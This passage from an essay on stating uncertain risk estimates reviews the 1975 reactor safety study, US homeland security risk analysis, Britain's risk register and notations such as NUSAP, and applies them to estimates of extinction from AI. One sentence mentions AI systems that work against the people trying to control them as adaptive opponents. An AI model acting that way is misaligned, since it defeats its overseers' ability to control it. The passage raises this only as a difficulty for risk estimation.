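One of the reviewers' examples concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and started from a figure of about 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If the rods failed independently, the answer would be 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, it would be 1 in a million. The team multiplied the two answers and took the square root, which gives 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would give about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The choice resembles the one that took Bates's estimate for AI from 9.65% to 1.6%, but here the two starting numbers were guesses as well. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote, though they didn't think this calculation mattered more than others to the study's overall result.

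They recommended giving only an upper and a lower bound when data are this thin, provided the bounds are close enough together to be useful. They also found a better way to use the existing evidence. During a test in Germany, operators had discovered that a reactor's emergency shutdown system wasn't working, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If operators test the system monthly, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before somebody finds it, so the chance that the system is out of action when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's figure.

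The reviewers called subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", as long as the analysts identified them clearly and said where they stopped being valid. Their example of good ones was racetrack odds, which match the results closely over the long run because experienced people set them. They also noted that engineers in the study had guessed the chances of particular steps toward a meltdown, usually steps they knew from experience, and that nobody had guessed the chance of a meltdown directly. The reviewers worried most about steps with no experience behind them, such as the failure of the steel vessel that holds the fuel, and wanted extra caution about any result that depended heavily on one. By that standard, most estimates of extinction from AI need extra caution, because nobody has experience of the last steps and many people guess the total directly.

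In January 1979 the commission accepted the review. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress in a statement that the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The reviewers had complained that the summary gave the public misplaced confidence in the figures and made reactors look better beside other risks than the study justified. Lewis told the commissioners that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary.

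The commission allowed the comparison, but told its staff that anyone who set the study's overall results beside other risks had to show the wide range of uncertainty and note how difficult it is to be highly confident in an estimate "well below the values set by experience". There is hardly any experience on which to base an estimate of AI risk, so high confidence is at least as difficult there.

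The same instructions did allow staff to rank one kind of reactor accident in the study against another, if the two were similar enough that gaps in the data would not distort the result. Two months later, a small coolant leak and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks and human error among the important sources of risk, and the reviewers had criticised the commission for paying them too little attention. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's credibility recovered after the accident, although its "unsound risk comparisons" had been one reason for its hostile reception.

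The ranking of reactor accidents probably held up better because the accidents being compared involved the same equipment and were assessed with the same records and methods, so some of the errors cancelled. Few errors cancel when reactor risk is compared with meteor risk. Estimates of AI risk and natural risk have even less in common, unless the same forecaster judges both.

### One scale for terrorism and floods

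Thirty years later, the US Department of Homeland Security had a similar problem. It was responsible for floods and hurricanes, which have long records, and for terrorist attacks, some of which have no precedent, and its analysts wanted to measure them all on a common scale. Congress asked for an outside review. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) advised against a common scale because the risks from terrorism and natural disasters "cannot be combined in one meaningful indicator of risk".

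The department broke risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. The committee thought this worked well for natural hazards. Hydrologists can extend a short record using traces that ancient floods left in the landscape, and modellers can check their predictions against past floods. Even so, such assessments are often off by a factor of three to ten, or more.

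Multiplication fails for terrorism because the three quantities affect one another. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can change targets in response to defences. Suppose, for example, that terrorists will attack one of two stations and are equally likely to choose either. An attack would succeed 60% of the time at the first and 50% at the second, so the overall chance of success is 55%. If guards cut the figure for the first station to 10%, the formula gives a new total of 30%, a drop of 25 points. But the terrorists can see the guards and go to the second station, where they still succeed 50% of the time, so the real drop is 5 points.

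The committee gave other reasons too. Analysts can't validate a model of an event that has never happened, because there is no outcome to compare it with. They assess terrorism and natural hazards by different methods. They also have trouble putting a value on the social effects of an attack, including the public's and the government's reactions, which may be much of what the terrorists want.

The committee also found a lot of false precision. One briefing gave a metal fence with barbed wire a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence a score of 13. Nobody from the department could say whether the ratio between the scores meant anything, but the presentation went on to compare more security measures on the same index. Another assessment gave its risk numbers to four significant figures. The department's emergency agency had handled its doubts more sensibly in some of its grant programmes,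 halving the weight of the threat score from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the rankings would depend less on assumptions about terrorists' intentions.

The committee recommended comparing the risks without a common unit, an approach it called comparative risk analysis. Officials would see the deaths, costs, social effects and uncertainties of each hazard side by side and then use their judgement. The National Research Council was more hopeful about using a single calculation to compare options than to compare hazards, since one option may help against several dangers. Training more epidemiologists, for instance, helps in both a natural outbreak and a biological attack.

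The argument applies only partly to extinction. Comparing consequences is mostly no longer a problem, because the death of everyone is the same outcome whatever causes it. Adaptive opponents are still a problem for engineered pandemics released deliberately and for AI systems that work against the people trying to control them, but much less so for laboratory accidents. The inability to validate the models is just as serious for AI as it was for terrorism.

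The committee also left officials to divide the money between hazards. Comparative risk analysis gives them more complete information, but it moves the judgement from the analyst to the official, who may explain it less clearly.

### Britain's shared chart

Since 2008 the British government has published a register of the most serious dangers to the country, drawn from a classified assessment. The register places deliberate attacks and other dangers on a single chart of likelihood against impact, which is a rougher version of what the committee advised against.

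The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials estimate the chance that each danger's "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen at least once within a set period. For an attack, they combine three parameters, informed by data and expert insight, into one percentage. They then convert all the percentages into scores from 1 to 5, so that readers can compare attacks with other dangers on the same scale.

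The UK has not always assessed natural hazards and attacks over the same period. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reports that one edition lengthened the period from two years to five, but only for dangers that nobody causes on purpose. The top likelihood score starts at 25%, and an attack that is 25% likely within two years would be about 51% likely within five if the risk stayed constant. An attack therefore needs roughly twice the five-year likelihood of a flood to get the top score. A shorter period may make sense for terrorism, since terrorists' plans can change quickly, but a reader who saw only the register's chart would not know that it used two periods.

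The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* reports that it adds seven dangers, including interference in elections and other democratic processes and cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems. Ministers linked the new cyber risks to the spread of more capable AI. The announcement describes the register as a planning tool, "not intended to be a prediction of future events". That description is reasonable for a document used by emergency planners, who need to know what to prepare for and can tolerate a rough likelihood, but it fits less well with a method that gives each danger a percentage chance of happening.

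The coarse scores avoid the false precision of the fence index. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a likelihood of 4, which covers everything from 5% to 25% and which few people would read as an exact forecast. But the scores are too coarse to distinguish extinction from lesser disasters. The guide gives a 5, the highest impact score, to both a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill and a failure of the water supply, and extinction would get the same score.

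The likelihood scores would hide as much. If each score below 4 covers a range five times lower than the one above it, the bottom score means less than 0.2%. Spread evenly over time, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is just under 0.2% in five years, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.02%, and Ord's total for natural risks is 0.0005%. All three would sit in the same corner of the chart, so a planner who used only the chart would have no reason to treat extinction from AI differently from extinction by asteroid, even though the superforecasters' figure is nearly 50 times Ord's.

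Because the source is classified, outsiders can't inspect the intelligence behind a score for a terrorist attack and have to trust the people who produced it, whereas they can check a flood estimate against rainfall and river levels. In The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, a report on the 2023 edition, the cabinet minister Oliver Dowden says the government wants to publish as much as possible so that businesses can prepare.

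### Reporting a figure with its quality

Wide bands are one way to show that a number is rough. Another is to keep the number and state its quality beside it, and several organisations and researchers have proposed ways to do this.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. One describes likelihood, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The other describes confidence, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The panel can therefore give two findings the same probability while indicating that one has much stronger support.

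American intelligence agencies separate likelihood from confidence even more strictly. Their common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. A reader told that analysts have "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can easily confuse how sure they are with how likely the attack is.

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a fuller notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range of error, the assessment is a judgement of the figure's reliability, and the pedigree describes how people arrived at the figure. A NUSAP entry for the 1975 reactor study would have put the factor-of-five spread next to a pedigree that included engineers' guesses and the lack of meltdowns to check against.

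Gregory Lewis suggests that people still give a precise probability, but add how far they expect it to move if they studied the question longer. This puts Keynes's weight of evidence into a form readers can use.

The table gives the natural and AI figures in NUSAP notation, with a last row for Lewis's suggestion. The natural figure is the average from the prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and the AI figures are the tournament medians.

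| | Extinction from natural causes | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 1 in 16,000 | 3% (AI experts); 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Unit | Chance per century, for hazards no worse now than for our ancestors | Chance by 2100, as judged in 2022 |
| Spread | 1 in 2,000 with the uniform prior; the record sets no lower limit | Middle half of answers: 0.25% to 12% (experts); near zero to 1% (superforecasters) |
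| Assessment | High confidence in the ceiling of 1 in 870; low confidence in the exact figure | Low confidence |
| Pedigree | 200,000 years of survival and a chosen prior, checked against other species and past catastrophes | Opinions, with no past cases and no agreed model |
| Movement | Ceiling fell by about a third when researchers used an older fossil | Superforecasters' figure rose about fourfold when they supposed that cheap human-level AI had arrived |

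The same information can also be stated in the form that the climate panel and the intelligence agencies use. Natural hazards very likely have less than a 1 in 870 chance of killing everyone this century, provided that modern life hasn't made them more dangerous. Confidence in that is high because several kinds of evidence agree. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. Confidence in both figures is low because nobody has a record or a tested model to check them against.

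"Very likely" has a clear meaning in the first of those sentences, because natural hazards have an underlying rate, and under both priors that rate is at least 90% likely to be below the ceiling. If Deutsch is right, AI has no such rate, so a claim that its risk is very likely below some figure is harder to interpret.

Lewis's suggestion avoids that problem because people can check a forecaster's prediction of how far her estimate will move. She can write down 0.38% today, along with the range in which she expects her estimate to be in 2030, and see then whether she was right. Her current estimate must also equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If it is 0.38%, she can give at most about a 1 in 8 chance to ending up at the experts' 3%, since 0.38 divided by 3 is about 0.13. If she thinks she is more likely than that to come round to the experts' view, her current figure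 is too low.

A much simpler online proposal would keep the percent sign for probabilities that come from data and use the sign ‰ for those that express a belief. But ‰ already means "per thousand", so many readers would take a belief of 10‰ to be 1%. The proposal's author concedes that not everyone would adopt the change, and that keeping the old sign for one of the two kinds would probably add to the confusion. Neither sign would suit a figure that mixes data with belief, such as Ord's for supervolcanoes.

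All of these conventions work only if people repeat the whole entry. The notes to Rasmussen's charts gave uncertainty factors of five, but the passages of the 1975 press release that Hendrie later reproduced give the ratio of 10,000 without any range. In the Homeland Security review, the National Research Council committee heard about a terrorism model that could show the uncertainty in its results, though analysts usually left the uncertainty out because they believed officials didn't want to see it. After 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its staff to send out the reactor study only with a copy of the critical review enclosed, so readers no longer had to look for the caveats.
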